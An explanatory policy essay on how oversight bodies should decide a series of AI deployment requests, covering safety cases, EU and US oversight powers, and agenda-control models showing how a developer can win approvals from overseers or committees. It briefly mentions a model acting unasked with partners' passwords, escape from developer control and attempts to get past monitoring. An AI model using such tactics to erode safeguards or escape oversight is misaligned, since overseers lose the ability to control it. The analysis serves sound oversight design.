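# Approving AI deployments in steps: how oversight bodies should handle a series of safety-case requests

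## Requests, safety cases and the bodies that decide on them

Companies that build advanced AI systems usually release a new one in stages, first to employees, then to a few outside partners, then to anyone with an account. Some months later the company has a more capable successor and repeats the process. Before each stage, somebody has to decide whether the next step is safe enough. The developer is the company that wants to take the step. The overseer is the body that can approve or refuse it, which may be a government agency, the company's own board or a licensed third party. A request is a proposal to widen the use of a system or raise its capability, including by further training. A series is a run of requests from one developer, about the same system or its successors, which the overseer decides one after another.

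An invented developer with a new model, M, might put four requests to its overseer in a year:

1. January, internal use. The developer wants 2,000 employees to use M for programming and research. The overseer decides whether M may work on the company's own network, where it can touch source code, security tools and the training of later models.
2. April, selected partners. Forty firms would get access. The overseer decides whether people whom the developer can't supervise directly may use M, and which safeguards have to be running while they do.
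3. July, general release. Anybody could open an account. The overseer decides whether the safeguards will hold against people who set out to break them.
4. December, a successor. The developer has trained M further and wants to move M's users to the result, M2. The overseer decides how much of what everyone learned about M still holds for M2.

Some companies treat internal use as a separate decision, though it is easy to overlook because the public never sees it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), who heads global affairs at OpenAI, writes that the company had to evaluate the alignment of its Astra model (roughly, whether the model acts as people intend) before more of its staff could use it.

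### What a safety case contains

The developer supports each request with an argument that the step is safe, and in many industries that argument takes the form of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for use in a particular setting. The top claim is about an outcome, for instance that the yearly chance of a catastrophe stays below some figure. The developer chooses sub-claims so that if all of them hold, the top claim holds too. Each sub-claim needs evidence, such as test results or reports from people who tried to break the system. The developer also has to state the setting in which the argument is valid and when it lapses.

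A miniature case for M's April request could run to four lines:

- Claim: forty named firms can use M through the developer's servers, with less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
- Sub-claims: (a) M can't give a novice working help with a biological weapon; (b) the developer's monitoring will catch partner staff who try to use M for a cyberattack.
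- Evidence: for (a), tests in which biologists scored M's answers; for (b), a trial in which hired attackers tried to get past the monitoring and failed.
- Setting and period: these forty firms, with the monitoring switched on, for twelve months or until further training uses more than a tenth of the computing power of the original training run.

The risk figure and the tenth follow a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, who offer it as an illustration and don't claim it would be enough for a real system.

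A reviewer can find two problems even in these four lines. First, both sub-claims concern people who misuse M. Neither covers what M might do unasked while running for hours with a partner's passwords, so both could be true and the top claim still false. Second, an operating record can't realistically establish a rate as low as 1 in 10 million. If a system runs for *n* years without a catastrophe, that record shows only that the rate is below about 3/*n* per year, at the usual 95% confidence. Establishing 1 in 10 million from the record alone would take about 30 million years of operation, so the figure has to come from the argument and is only as reliable as the argument.

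Buhl and colleagues presume that a system is unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it isn't. In the process they describe, the developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator then decides. Sometimes one regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision.

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries, including petrochemicals, transport, defence and aerospace, adopted them as accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened confidence in regulation by fixed design rules.

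Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence. They also report that critics see a risk of false assurance, because an adequate case is hard to write and hard to review. Feakins and colleagues make a more specific criticism of AI safety cases, which applies directly to a series of requests. In older industries, engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they take the system out of service. Researchers writing about AI have mostly focused on a single deployment decision after the developer has built the system, and the safety argument is often little more than that testers found nothing wrong. On their account, aircraft engines are safe because of choices engineers made throughout the design, with testing as one step among many. For M, if the developer writes four cases and each covers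 only its own step, nobody has made an argument about the year as a whole.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of the day. Its plan, set out in *Safety cases at AISI*, was to write sketches instead and state openly which research problems remained unsolved. An overseer who gets a request for a much stronger successor, like the December request, may therefore have to decide on an argument with acknowledged gaps. The overseer might also have a risk case, in which someone other than the developer argues that the system isn't safe enough.

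### Approval, notification and voluntary review

The same safety case can go to overseers with very different powers. Under approval, the developer may not take the step until the overseer agrees. Under notification, the developer must tell the overseer about the step, and perhaps hand over the safety case, but may then go ahead; an overseer that objects needs a separate power to stop it. Under voluntary review, the developer chooses whether to show the overseer anything and may ignore its response.

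In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) sketched how a government could move from notification to approval. Companies would first notify the government of plans for the largest training runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, possibly as a safety case, and eventually they would need permission before starting a run, as they already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. At a second checkpoint, before release, regulators could authorise deployment based on independent tests or require more tests and stronger safeguards. By December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States had written the release checkpoint into law for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task.

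### Who could refuse what at the end of 2026

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers, though a developer doesn't need its consent to release a general-purpose model in the EU. Its AI Office escalates in steps. Under *Article 91*, it can request documents and information. Under *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model itself if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate an EU-wide risk, and it can ask for access to the model, including its source code. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a developer mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that these powers are backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

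At least for mitigation, the overseer has to make a case against the model, whereas in a safety case the developer has to argue that the model is safe. Before the Commission can request mitigation measures under that article, its own evaluation must have produced a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. Christoph considers the unit responsible for this work badly understaffed. The developer can also offer commitments during talks, and the Commission can then make them binding and close the matter.

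The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the summer's amendments to the Act, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems, left this date unchanged. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. In November the Commission went back to OpenAI and Anthropic with questions about recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports this together with an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to use its other enforcement powers, namely evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what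 developers declare about themselves. Judging by that letter, the Commission had not yet publicly gone beyond requesting information.

In the United States, no federal statute requires a developer to get approval for a release. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. Its section 3(c) disclaims any authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", a clause that the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* treats as the most important in the order. A writer for Just Security argued that month that Trump couldn't lawfully have gone further without an existing statute to rely on or a new one from Congress. Officials reportedly finished the framework in August but still hadn't published it on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions*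 (2026) noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covers. How voluntary the framework is in practice is disputed. After the government cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable 5, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto preapproval regime.

The November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, may change this. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add incident reporting, disclosure and audits. A group of business leaders wanted to go further and give the government authority to halt the deployment of models that carry a catastrophic risk. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would let the Commerce Department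 stop a model only if it persuaded a federal judge that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey from late November, lists several such proposals in Congress, none of which had passed.

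The states have introduced disclosure and audit rules. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks (their general plans for managing risk) and to report critical incidents within 15 days. New York opened a registration portal in November for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 1 January 2027, these developers must publish frameworks and transparency reports and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois also requires yearly independent audits, starting in 2028 according to Tam, while Connecticut requires only internal reporting channels and protection for whistleblowers. Under these rules, a state office can punish a developer for a missing report but can't refuse the release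 that the report describes.

The remaining overseer is the developer's own board, or the committee it has put in charge. It has the widest power of any overseer, since it can refuse internal use, further training, partner access or release at any time and for any reason. It's also the least independent, because the company that gains from the launch supplies the evidence and sets the standard. Lehane acknowledges that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" for these risks. He also promises that OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, but for now OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient.

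### What a refusal leaves in place

When an overseer refuses a request, the result is the fallback, which is whatever stays in force without the approval. Comparing the request with an ideal of safety is a mistake, because that ideal usually isn't one of the options.

As an invented example, suppose M is already public, and the overseer estimates that it brings $10 million a year in benefits and $30 million in expected harm, a net loss of $20 million. The developer asks to replace it with M2, which has the same benefits and $20 million in expected harm, a net loss of $10 million. M2 is worse than having no model, but if refusal leaves M running, the overseer should approve M2 because, by its own estimates, that halves the loss. If the overseer could also withdraw M, it could reduce the net loss to zero by doing so and refusing M2, so it should refuse even though nothing about M2 has changed.

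The fallback also changes during a series, because every approval becomes part of the fallback for the next request. If the overseer refuses the January request, nobody uses M. If it refuses the July request, 2,000 employees and forty firms go on using M, because it approved use by the employees in January and by the firms in April.

The effect of refusing a request or doing nothing also depends on the overseer's legal powers. Where a developer needs approval, the new model stays off the market if the overseer does nothing. In the EU, the model stays on sale if the Commission does nothing, and under Anthropic's draft bill it would stay available until a judge ordered otherwise. If a company board refuses a request, the model stays in whatever use it already had, and management can return the next month with a smaller request. A careful overseer also has to guess whether a smaller request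 will follow and what rival developers will release in the meantime. These guesses are much less reliable than the figures above.

In most of these arrangements the developer decides what to ask for and in what order, which makes it the agenda-setter. An overseer that can refuse proposals but can't make them is a veto player. Does a developer that reaches general release through several requests get more approved by such an overseer than one that asks for it outright? If so, how much of the gain comes from control of the agenda? How much of the gain remains under inspection, where the overseer checks the evidence itself instead of reading the developer's account?

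## Checking whether a series of requests can win more than a single one

Under the simplest assumptions, a developer that splits one large request into several gets less approved. This answer is based on a model of budget referendums in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978). A public body, such as a school board, proposes a budget, and residents can only vote yes or no. If they vote no, a fallback set by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The official who writes the proposal wants to spend as much as possible. A school superintendent, for example, may sincerely believe that more money for schools is good for everybody. The model assumes that the official knows what the voters want, everybody knows what each budget would lead to, and there is only one vote.

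A developer asking one overseer to approve a deployment is in much the same position as the school board asking voters to approve spending.

### One request or two

We can place every possible deployment on a line from 0 (no deployment) to 1 (full deployment). The developer wants 1. The overseer's ideal is 0.3, and its loss is the distance from that point, so it loses 0.1 at both 0.2 and 0.4. Nobody uses the system yet, so the fallback is 0, where the overseer loses 0.3.

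With one request, the developer can win 0.6. The overseer loses 0.3 whether it approves or refuses that request, and the model assumes that an indifferent voter votes yes. The overseer would refuse 0.61. It would much prefer 0.3 to 0.6, but nobody offers it 0.3.

Now suppose the developer first asks for 0.2. The overseer approves, because its loss falls from 0.3 to 0.1. But 0.2 is now the fallback, so refusing the next request would leave the overseer with a loss of only 0.1, and it will accept only a position that keeps its loss at or below that. The most the developer can get next is 0.4, a third less than it could have had if it hadn't started small.

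For any fallback *f* below 0.3, the most the developer can win is 0.6 − *f*. From 0.3 upwards it can win nothing more.

| First request | Most the developer can win next | Where the series ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | nothing more | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | nothing more | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | nothing more | 0.6 |

The worst first request a developer can make is for the overseer's ideal. For the invented model M, suppose access for forty partners is at 0.2 and general release with some limits is at 0.6. An overseer that would have agreed to general release in January, when the alternative was no deployment, will refuse it in July, when the alternative is partner access.

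This also holds for other numbers, and when losses don't grow evenly in both directions. Romer and Rosenthal prove that as long as the fallback is below what the median voter wants, raising it never raises the budget the official can win. They assume only that each voter has one favourite budget and likes other budgets less the further they are from it on either side. If such a voter prefers a large budget to a medium fallback, they must also prefer it to a small fallback, which is even further below their favourite. So when the fallback gets smaller, the official loses no votes for a given large budget and may gain some.

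An overseer can gain by giving up some control. If the rules let the developer deploy up to 0.2 without asking, the fallback if the overseer refuses is 0.2, so the developer can win approval for only 0.4, and the overseer loses 0.1 instead of 0.3. Romer and Rosenthal found the same with taxes. A large majority of voters may be better off when the official can levy some tax without their consent, because the official can no longer threaten them with having no service at all.

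The other concerns approvals that expire. In the 1970s Congress considered a bill that would have required the budget authority of federal programmes to be renewed at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could strengthen the agencies it was supposed to discipline, because Congress would then have to choose between the agency's proposal and nothing. If the overseer approves 0.2 for one year only, and a refusal at the end of the year means 0, the developer can win 0.6 again. An expiry date helps the overseer only if the overseer can renew the old permission on its own initiative or would be content with 0.

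### The argument for a series of any length

Romer and Rosenthal dealt with a single vote and left sequences to later work. The argument below is a derivation from their assumptions and not a theorem of theirs. It needs four premises:

1. There is one overseer, and it ranks outcomes consistently. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C, and the ranking stays the same throughout the series.
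2. The overseer knows what each step will do.
3. It can refuse at no cost, and a refusal leaves the present deployment in place.
4. The developer knows what the overseer will accept and may ask for anything it likes.

The starting position is *x*₀, and the positions after each approval are *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ. *V*(*x*) is how good position *x* is in the overseer's ranking.

An overseer that doesn't look ahead judges each request against the current fallback and approves it only if the new position is at least as good. So *V*(*x*₁) ≥ *V*(*x*₀), *V*(*x*₂) ≥ *V*(*x*₁), and so on to the end of the series. Because the ranking is consistent, it follows that *V*(*x*ₙ) ≥ *V*(*x*₀), which is the condition for the same overseer to approve *x*ₙ as a single request on the first day. The developer can therefore reach in one request any position it can reach through a series. The reverse is false, since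 a developer that has already won 0.2 can't get to 0.6.

An overseer that looks ahead might approve wider use that it dislikes, because it expects the next request to add a safeguard that more than makes up for it. An approved step may then be worse than the one before, which breaks the chain of inequalities. The conclusion still holds, because this overseer could refuse every request and keep *x*₀. If it correctly foresees how the series will go and still chooses to approve, *x*ₙ must be at least as good for it as *x*₀. So *V*(*x*ₙ) ≥ *V*(*x*₀) again, and the developer could have had *x*ₙ by asking for it outright.

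The result is the same if the overseer also counts benefits and harms along the way. The overseer approves the last step only if the end is at least as good as the position just before it. One step earlier, it could have stopped permanently but chose to continue through later positions, none of them better than the end. So the end must also be at least as good as the position where it could have stopped, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the start.

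If the overseer can refuse the second request without losing anything, fear of that request is no reason to refuse a harmless first one. Someone who opposes M's internal use in January because they expect it to end in general release therefore has to explain which premise of the argument fails. There may be a good explanation, for instance that once 2,000 employees have built their work around M, the company's board won't be willing to refuse anything that keeps it running. In that case, the danger is that refusing later would be harder, and the overseer can look for ways to limit that difficulty.

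*V* is also only the overseer's own ranking. If the overseer cares too little about some risk, a single request or a series of them can harm the public even when every step is an improvement according to *V*.

### Whether the developer gains and whether the overseer loses

People who complain that a developer got its way in small steps may mean that the developer won more than it would have by asking once, or that the overseer ended up worse off than it began. Neither can happen under the four premises, but when a premise fails, one can happen without the other.

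Suppose the developer doesn't know that the overseer's ideal is 0.3. If it could make only one request, it would play safe and ask for 0.4. If it can ask again after a refusal, it can start with 0.8, which the overseer refuses, and then get approval for 0.6. (This assumes that the overseer approves any request that leaves it no worse off and never refuses just to get a better offer.) The extra chance gains the developer 0.2. The overseer ends with a loss of 0.3, the same as at the start, but it would have been better off if the developer had had only one chance and asked for 0.4.

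Suppose instead that the developer makes a single request for 0.6 and its safety case leaves out a fault, so that the real position is 0.8. The overseer loses 0.5 and would have been better off refusing. An inspection that found the fault would have prevented the false approval, but a rule against splitting requests would have made no difference because there was only one request. In the first case, the developer told the overseer nothing untrue, so inspection would not help, but a limit on repeated requests would.

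In the basic model, a single take-it-or-leave-it request leaves an overseer that wanted 0.3 at 0.6. This outcome is easily blamed on a series of requests, but it comes from agenda control in a single vote. The series that went through 0.2 would have left the overseer at 0.4.

### When nobody knows what a step will do

The second premise is a lot to ask of anybody who approves an AI system. Callander and McCarty, in *Agenda Control under Policy Uncertainty*, drop it. According to their own summary for the *American Journal of Political Science*, they keep one proposer and one voter, but neither knows for sure what a policy will lead to. A change may undershoot, overshoot or push things in the wrong direction. They find that this overturns three lessons of the original model:

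- Under certainty, a proposal passes whenever there is an outcome that both sides prefer to the fallback. Under uncertainty, the risk can make the voter refuse even then, so the range of fallbacks that nobody can change gets wider.
- Under certainty, a worse fallback for the voter never hurts the proposer. Under uncertainty, the proposer does best with a middling amount of leverage.
- Under certainty, there is a limit to how badly the voter can end up, because the proposer won't push policy beyond its own ideal. Under uncertainty that floor disappears.

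An invented example, much simpler than a full model, shows how such results can come about. Let losses be the *square* of the distance from the ideal, so that one big miss counts for more than several small ones. With certain outcomes nothing changes, because the overseer still likes 0 and 0.6 equally. Now make each step a gamble. On average it lands where the developer said it would, but with a variance (the average squared miss) of 0.3 times the size of the step. The overseer's expected loss is then the squared distance between the requested position and its ideal, plus the variance. From a fallback *f* it approves a step of size *d* only if

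(*f* + *d* − 0.3)² + 0.3*d* ≤ (0.3 − *f*)²

which simplifies to *d* ≤ 0.3 − 2*f*. From 0, the developer can now win a step of 0.3, half of what it could win under certainty. From 0.15 or above it can win nothing, whereas under certainty the overseer dug in only at 0.3. At a fallback of 0.2, both sides would prefer a guaranteed 0.3, but the overseer won't gamble to get there.

We can see how less disagreement between the two sides affects leverage by moving the overseer's ideal to 0.7 and keeping everything else the same.

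| Fallback | Where the developer ends up under certainty | What it asks for under uncertainty | Its expected loss under uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

When outcomes are certain, the developer gets everything it wants with any fallback of 0.4 or lower. When outcomes are uncertain, it does best with a fallback of 0.4. With a fallback of 0, the overseer would accept almost any request, but a larger move away from the fallback is riskier for both of them. Under certainty, the overseer's loss is at most 0.09, however bad the fallback. With a fallback of 0 and uncertain outcomes, its expected loss is 0.28, but it still approves because refusing would mean a loss of 0.49.

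Callander and McCarty think their predictions fit Clinton's 2012 study of congressional votes on the minimum wage better than the original predictions do. The minimum wage is a reasonable test because people disagree a great deal about the effects of raising it, but it is only one policy and very different from AI. In the invented example, uncertainty also grows with the size of the step, which is doubtful for AI. A modest amount of further training might change M's behaviour more than admitting another thirty partners would.

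Uncertainty about outcomes matters more when the developer can ask again, because the first attempt may miss the range of policies that nobody can change, and the proposer can then try again. If outcomes were certain, a second round would add little, since a policy that reaches that range stays there. Callander and McCarty describe a process in which the two sides bargain, see what happens and strike new deals.

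The simple example can be extended to a series of requests in the same way. The overseer's ideal is again 0.3 and the fallback is 0. The developer requests a step of 0.3, and a coin toss decides the outcome. Half the time deployment stays where it is, and half the time it rises to 0.6, which gives the variance of 0.09 that the rule requires. If nothing changes, the developer makes the same request again. If deployment reaches 0.6, the developer stops, because the overseer would refuse more and the developer doesn't want less. The chance of having reached 0.6 is 1/2 after one request, 3/4 after two and 7/8 after three, so average deployment rises from 0.3 to 0.45 and then to 0.525.

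Here the developer gains more from a series of requests than from a single request of this kind, even though the overseer is consistent, can refuse freely and has made no mistake. The developer could gain as much from a single request only by asking for permission to keep trying until something worked. The overseer isn't worse off, since it loses 0.09 at either position.

The overseer can still end up worse off through bad luck. For example, a step might land at 0.2 nine times in ten and at 0.9 once in ten. The expected loss is 0.045, half the loss of staying at 0, so the overseer should approve. But one time in ten it will then lose 0.36, four times its loss at 0, and the developer won't volunteer to go back. The general argument therefore holds only on average. If the overseer's estimates are right and it approves only steps it expects to be improvements, it can expect to end no worse off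 than it started.

Callander and McCarty report that over a long horizon the two sides make much the same deals as they would in a single round, because the proposer controls the agenda again each time. In the coin-toss example, the overseer only just accepts each later request, so it expects to gain nothing from them. Even if it foresees those requests, it therefore approves the first step on the same terms as if no others could follow.

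*Agenda Control under Policy Uncertainty* (2024) states in its abstract that agenda control makes legislators less willing to experiment, so they learn less and outcomes are worse than they could be. If this carries over to AI, some overseers will turn down small pilots that would have taught them something useful, because the developer writes the next request and will get most of the benefit of what everyone learned. Giving the overseer some say over that next request would remedy this.

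### Premises that can fail

Besides uncertainty about consequences, there are six ways in which the argument can break down and a series can win the developer more:

- A divided committee may have no consistent ranking, and Dahm and Glazer (2012), in *How An Agenda Setter Induces Legislators to Adopt Policies They Oppose*, give a two-period example in which every legislator votes for a proposal that harms them all, because the agenda-setter threatens to leave opponents out of a later deal.
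- A developer that doesn't know the overseer's limit can learn about it from refusals, although Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, show that being able to ask again can also leave the proposer worse off than a single offer would.
- If the overseer measures each request against the latest version and tolerates a little extra risk each time, the comparison point drifts, and the total can grow to something it would have refused outright.
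- If the overseer doesn't inspect the evidence, it may approve steps that make things worse while believing that each one is an improvement.
- If the developer can repeat a refused request cheaply, a single mistaken approval is enough, and Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, already considered how an official might exploit a sequence of elections.
- Approvals can change the fallback in ways that make later refusals costly, for instance when customers come to depend on a system, and in the model of Acharya and Ortner (2017), in *Searching for Policy Reforms*, early agreements determine where policy ends up in the long run.

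All these results come from political economy, where the parties bargain over budgets and laws. Researchers have started to apply game theory to AI releases, as in *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), but a search found no formal model of a series of AI safety cases. The borrowed models fit AI oversight least well in their assumptions about who knows what. In Romer and Rosenthal's referendums, everybody knows what the budget will buy, and in Callander and McCarty's account, the uncertainty affects both sides. But a developer that has spent months testing M knows things about it that the overseer doesn't, and the developer also writes the safety case.

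## Setting the rules on who may propose what, and when

The argument that a developer gains no more from a series of requests than from a single one assumes that there is one overseer with a consistent ranking of the options, and that the developer knows what that overseer will accept. But many bodies that decide on AI systems are committees, and majority voting can leave a committee without a consistent ranking even when each member has one. Developers also seldom know in advance what the overseer will accept. Rules on voting and proposals affect both problems, and some rules that look protective actually help the developer.

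### How a majority can vote itself into a worse position

Suppose a committee of three licenses a hypothetical model, M. Member A is responsible for the risk from biological weapons, B for cyberattacks, and C for what M might do without being asked. Each member cares only about the safety margin in their own field, which is the protection above the legal minimum, measured in points. Every point costs the developer money, so it wants the total as low as possible. At each meeting, the developer may propose a new package of margins, which passes with two votes.

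| Meeting | Margins of A, B and C | Votes in favour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 3, 3) | | 9 |
| First | (4, 4, 0) | A and B | 8 |
| Second | (5, 0, 1) | A and C | 6 |
| Third | (0, 1, 2) | B and C | 3 |

Each member votes for two of the three packages and gains a point from each, but is outvoted on the other and loses three to five points. By the end, all three members are worse off than at the start, and the developer has dropped two thirds of the safeguards it was paying for. If anybody had proposed (0, 1, 2) at the first meeting, all three would have voted against it.

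McKelvey showed in 1976 that an agenda-setter can exploit such cycles. When policies can differ in several respects, a well-chosen order of proposals can lead a majority to any outcome the agenda-setter likes, as Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) recount in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*. McKelvey assumed that voters compare each proposal only with the policy in force at the time and don't consider what will come next.

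### Why looking ahead may not help

Members who look ahead do better if the developer must submit its three proposals in advance and can't change them. They see that approving (5, 0, 1) at the second meeting would let (0, 1, 2) through at the third. A and B would rather keep (4, 4, 0), so they reject (5, 0, 1). The third proposal then fails too, because only C gains from it. The committee ends at (4, 4, 0), which is bad for C but leaves a total of 8 points instead of 3.

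A developer rarely has to commit itself like that. It can usually wait for the result of one vote before it writes the next proposal. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues study this case with voters who foresee everything and an agenda-setter who can't make binding promises. Their method, applied to the invented committee, works backwards from the last meeting. (The example assumes that if two packages cost the same, the developer favours A, then B.)

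1. At the last meeting, the developer offers the cheapest package that two members prefer to the one in force. From (5, 0, 1) that is (0, 1, 2), and from (4, 4, 0) it is (5, 0, 1).
2. At the second meeting, with (4, 4, 0) in force, approving (5, 0, 1) leads to (0, 1, 2). Refusing it only postpones it, because the developer will offer (5, 0, 1) again at the last meeting and win. B and C do better at (0, 1, 2), so they approve.
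3. At the first meeting, approving (4, 4, 0) therefore leads to (0, 1, 2). If the members refuse, (3, 3, 3) stays in force with two meetings left, and by the same reasoning those two meetings end at (5, 0, 1). B and C again do better at (0, 1, 2), so they approve.

So C votes for a package that takes away its whole margin, because it correctly expects to end with 2 points if it does and 1 otherwise. Foresight protects none of the three members, who would all be better off if they could promise each other to refuse everything, but at the last meeting two of them always gain by breaking the promise. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues suggest that voting blocs might weaken the agenda-setter, but leave the question to later work.

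Their theorem depends on a condition they call manipulability, which requires that for every policy except the agenda-setter's favourite, there is another that both the agenda-setter and a majority strictly prefer. If the condition holds and there are enough rounds, the agenda-setter gets its favourite policy, or something very close to it, from any starting point. In the example, the developer can offer only whole points, so it gets stuck at (0, 1, 2), because no package with a total below 3 would win two votes. If it can offer hundredths of a point, the packages become (3.01, 3.01, 0), (3.02, 0, 0.01) and (0, 0.01, 0.02), and the total falls to 0.03.

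The condition fails when proposals differ only in how far they go along a single line. Suppose the members' ideal deployments, on the earlier scale from 0 to 1, are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Starting from 0, the developer can get approval for 0.6, as it could from a single overseer with an ideal of 0.3, and further meetings won't increase that. With three or more independent dimensions, and members who judge a policy by its distance from their ideal, the condition almost always holds. It holds even when the members largely agree with each other and the developer's ideal is far from all of theirs.

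An AI deployment has at least three such dimensions, for instance the number of users, the tools the model may use and the amount of monitoring. A committee of experts therefore shouldn't assume that being like-minded makes it safe. But the theorem for this kind of policy guarantees success only after "sufficiently many" rounds, which could be far more than any developer will get. It also assumes that everyone knows what the others want and that only the final policy matters. In AI oversight, each approved step takes effect, and the members can learn from it before the next vote.

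### Supermajorities, unanimity and vetoes

A company might require a supermajority of its board before it launches a model above some level of capability. How much this protects depends on whether the developer's management can shift gains from one director to another, as it could shift safety margins in the example. If it can, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues show that a higher threshold mainly buys time. With *n* voters and *q* votes needed, the agenda-setter can get everything it wants in *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up. For a board of nine:

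| Votes needed | Rounds that are enough |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 9 |
| 9 | no number is enough |

Requiring six votes instead of five does not change this count. Requiring nine instead of eight gives every director a veto, so the theorem no longer applies, because it covers only rules under which nobody has one.

Unanimity stops the invented committee's decline at the first meeting, because C refuses (4, 4, 0) and any member can refuse a package that takes a point from them. But C can also refuse (9, 9, 2), which would triple the protection against biological weapons and cyberattacks while reducing protection elsewhere by one point. Members whose votes are indispensable can also demand something in return for them. If unanimity applies to every change, it also makes bad approvals harder to reverse. Once (5, 0, 1) is in force, B and C can't get back to (3, 3, 3), because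 A would lose two points and can block the change.

The committee can avoid that last problem by requiring unanimity only for steps that widen use or weaken a safeguard, and letting a simple majority restore safeguards or suspend the system. This may favour caution whatever the evidence, which matters if users rely on the system or if a delay keeps a safer successor off the market. That drawback seems acceptable for steps that would be hard to reverse. A simple majority will usually do for small steps that are easily reversed.

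A company could instead give a veto to one director, such as the one responsible for safety. On the invented committee, suppose a package needs C's vote and one other. The developer can then propose (4, 0, 4), which A and C support, followed by (0, 1, 5), which B and C support. C ends with more protection than before, while A and B have almost none. A veto protects what its holder cares about, so a board that uses one should make its safety director responsible for all the dangers, not just one. Any board rule also has a simpler weakness, which is that nine directors who all gain from a launch may approve it unanimously.

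### What the developer can learn from the votes

Committee members often know different things. One may have seen inspection results, while another has spoken to outside testers. In *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, Evdokimov (2024) studies an agenda-setter who doesn't know whether conditions favour a large change or a small one. Each voter has a private, imperfect signal about this. The agenda-setter makes proposals until one passes, and everybody can see who voted for what.

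Suppose two members must both approve a deployment, and each has run private tests on M. If M is fairly safe, both want a deployment of 0.45 but would accept up to 0.9 rather than have none. If it is less safe, they would accept at most 0.5. The tests went well, and the developer asks for 0.9. If both members refused, the developer would conclude that the tests had gone badly and ask for 0.5 instead, which both would much prefer. But if only one refuses, the developer learns nothing from the split vote and asks for 0.9 again. Because refusing alone would only cause a delay, each member approves a deployment that is hardly better for them than none.

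Evdokimov shows that when at least two votes are needed and all signals are equally reliable, the agenda-setter can get as much as if it had known the facts from the start. The result holds in the limit, as signals become almost perfect and players hardly mind waiting, and it describes the best of many equilibria for the agenda-setter. (In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone.) If one of the two members has much more reliable tests than the other, the developer treats that member's refusal as bad news however the other votes. The better-informed member can then bring the request down to 0.5 without the other's support.

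A higher voting threshold can even help the agenda-setter. Suppose a well-informed member wants 0.5, and the developer would retreat to 0.4 after a refusal. The member will accept anything up to 0.6, which is just as far from 0.5. Now the rules require one more vote, from someone so cautious that the developer would have to retreat to 0.3. To avoid ending up there, the well-informed member will accept 0.7. (The other members whose votes count must also prefer 0.7 to nothing when M is safe.)

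Evdokimov's agenda-setter knows less than the voters, whereas an AI developer usually knows more about its system than the overseer does. The results therefore apply best to what the developer doesn't know, such as the findings of an independent inspection. Members of the oversight body can protect themselves by discussing their findings and agreeing on a joint answer before they vote, since the trap depends on each of them deciding alone.

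The committee could also announce only whether a request passed. Evdokimov doesn't analyse this rule, but in his model the developer needs the voting record to tell one refusal from two, so a single refusal ought to carry more weight without it. The public has a good reason to want the record, because a member who approves everything should have to answer for it. Publishing the votes some months after the last decision in a series would let the public hold members to account without helping the developer write its next request.

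### Announcing the whole series, and what may go into one request

An overseer can ask the developer to list at the start every request it plans to make. This helps most when committee members would otherwise consider only one step at a time. Members who already foresee the later requests, as in the model of Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, learn nothing from a list that the developer is free to change.

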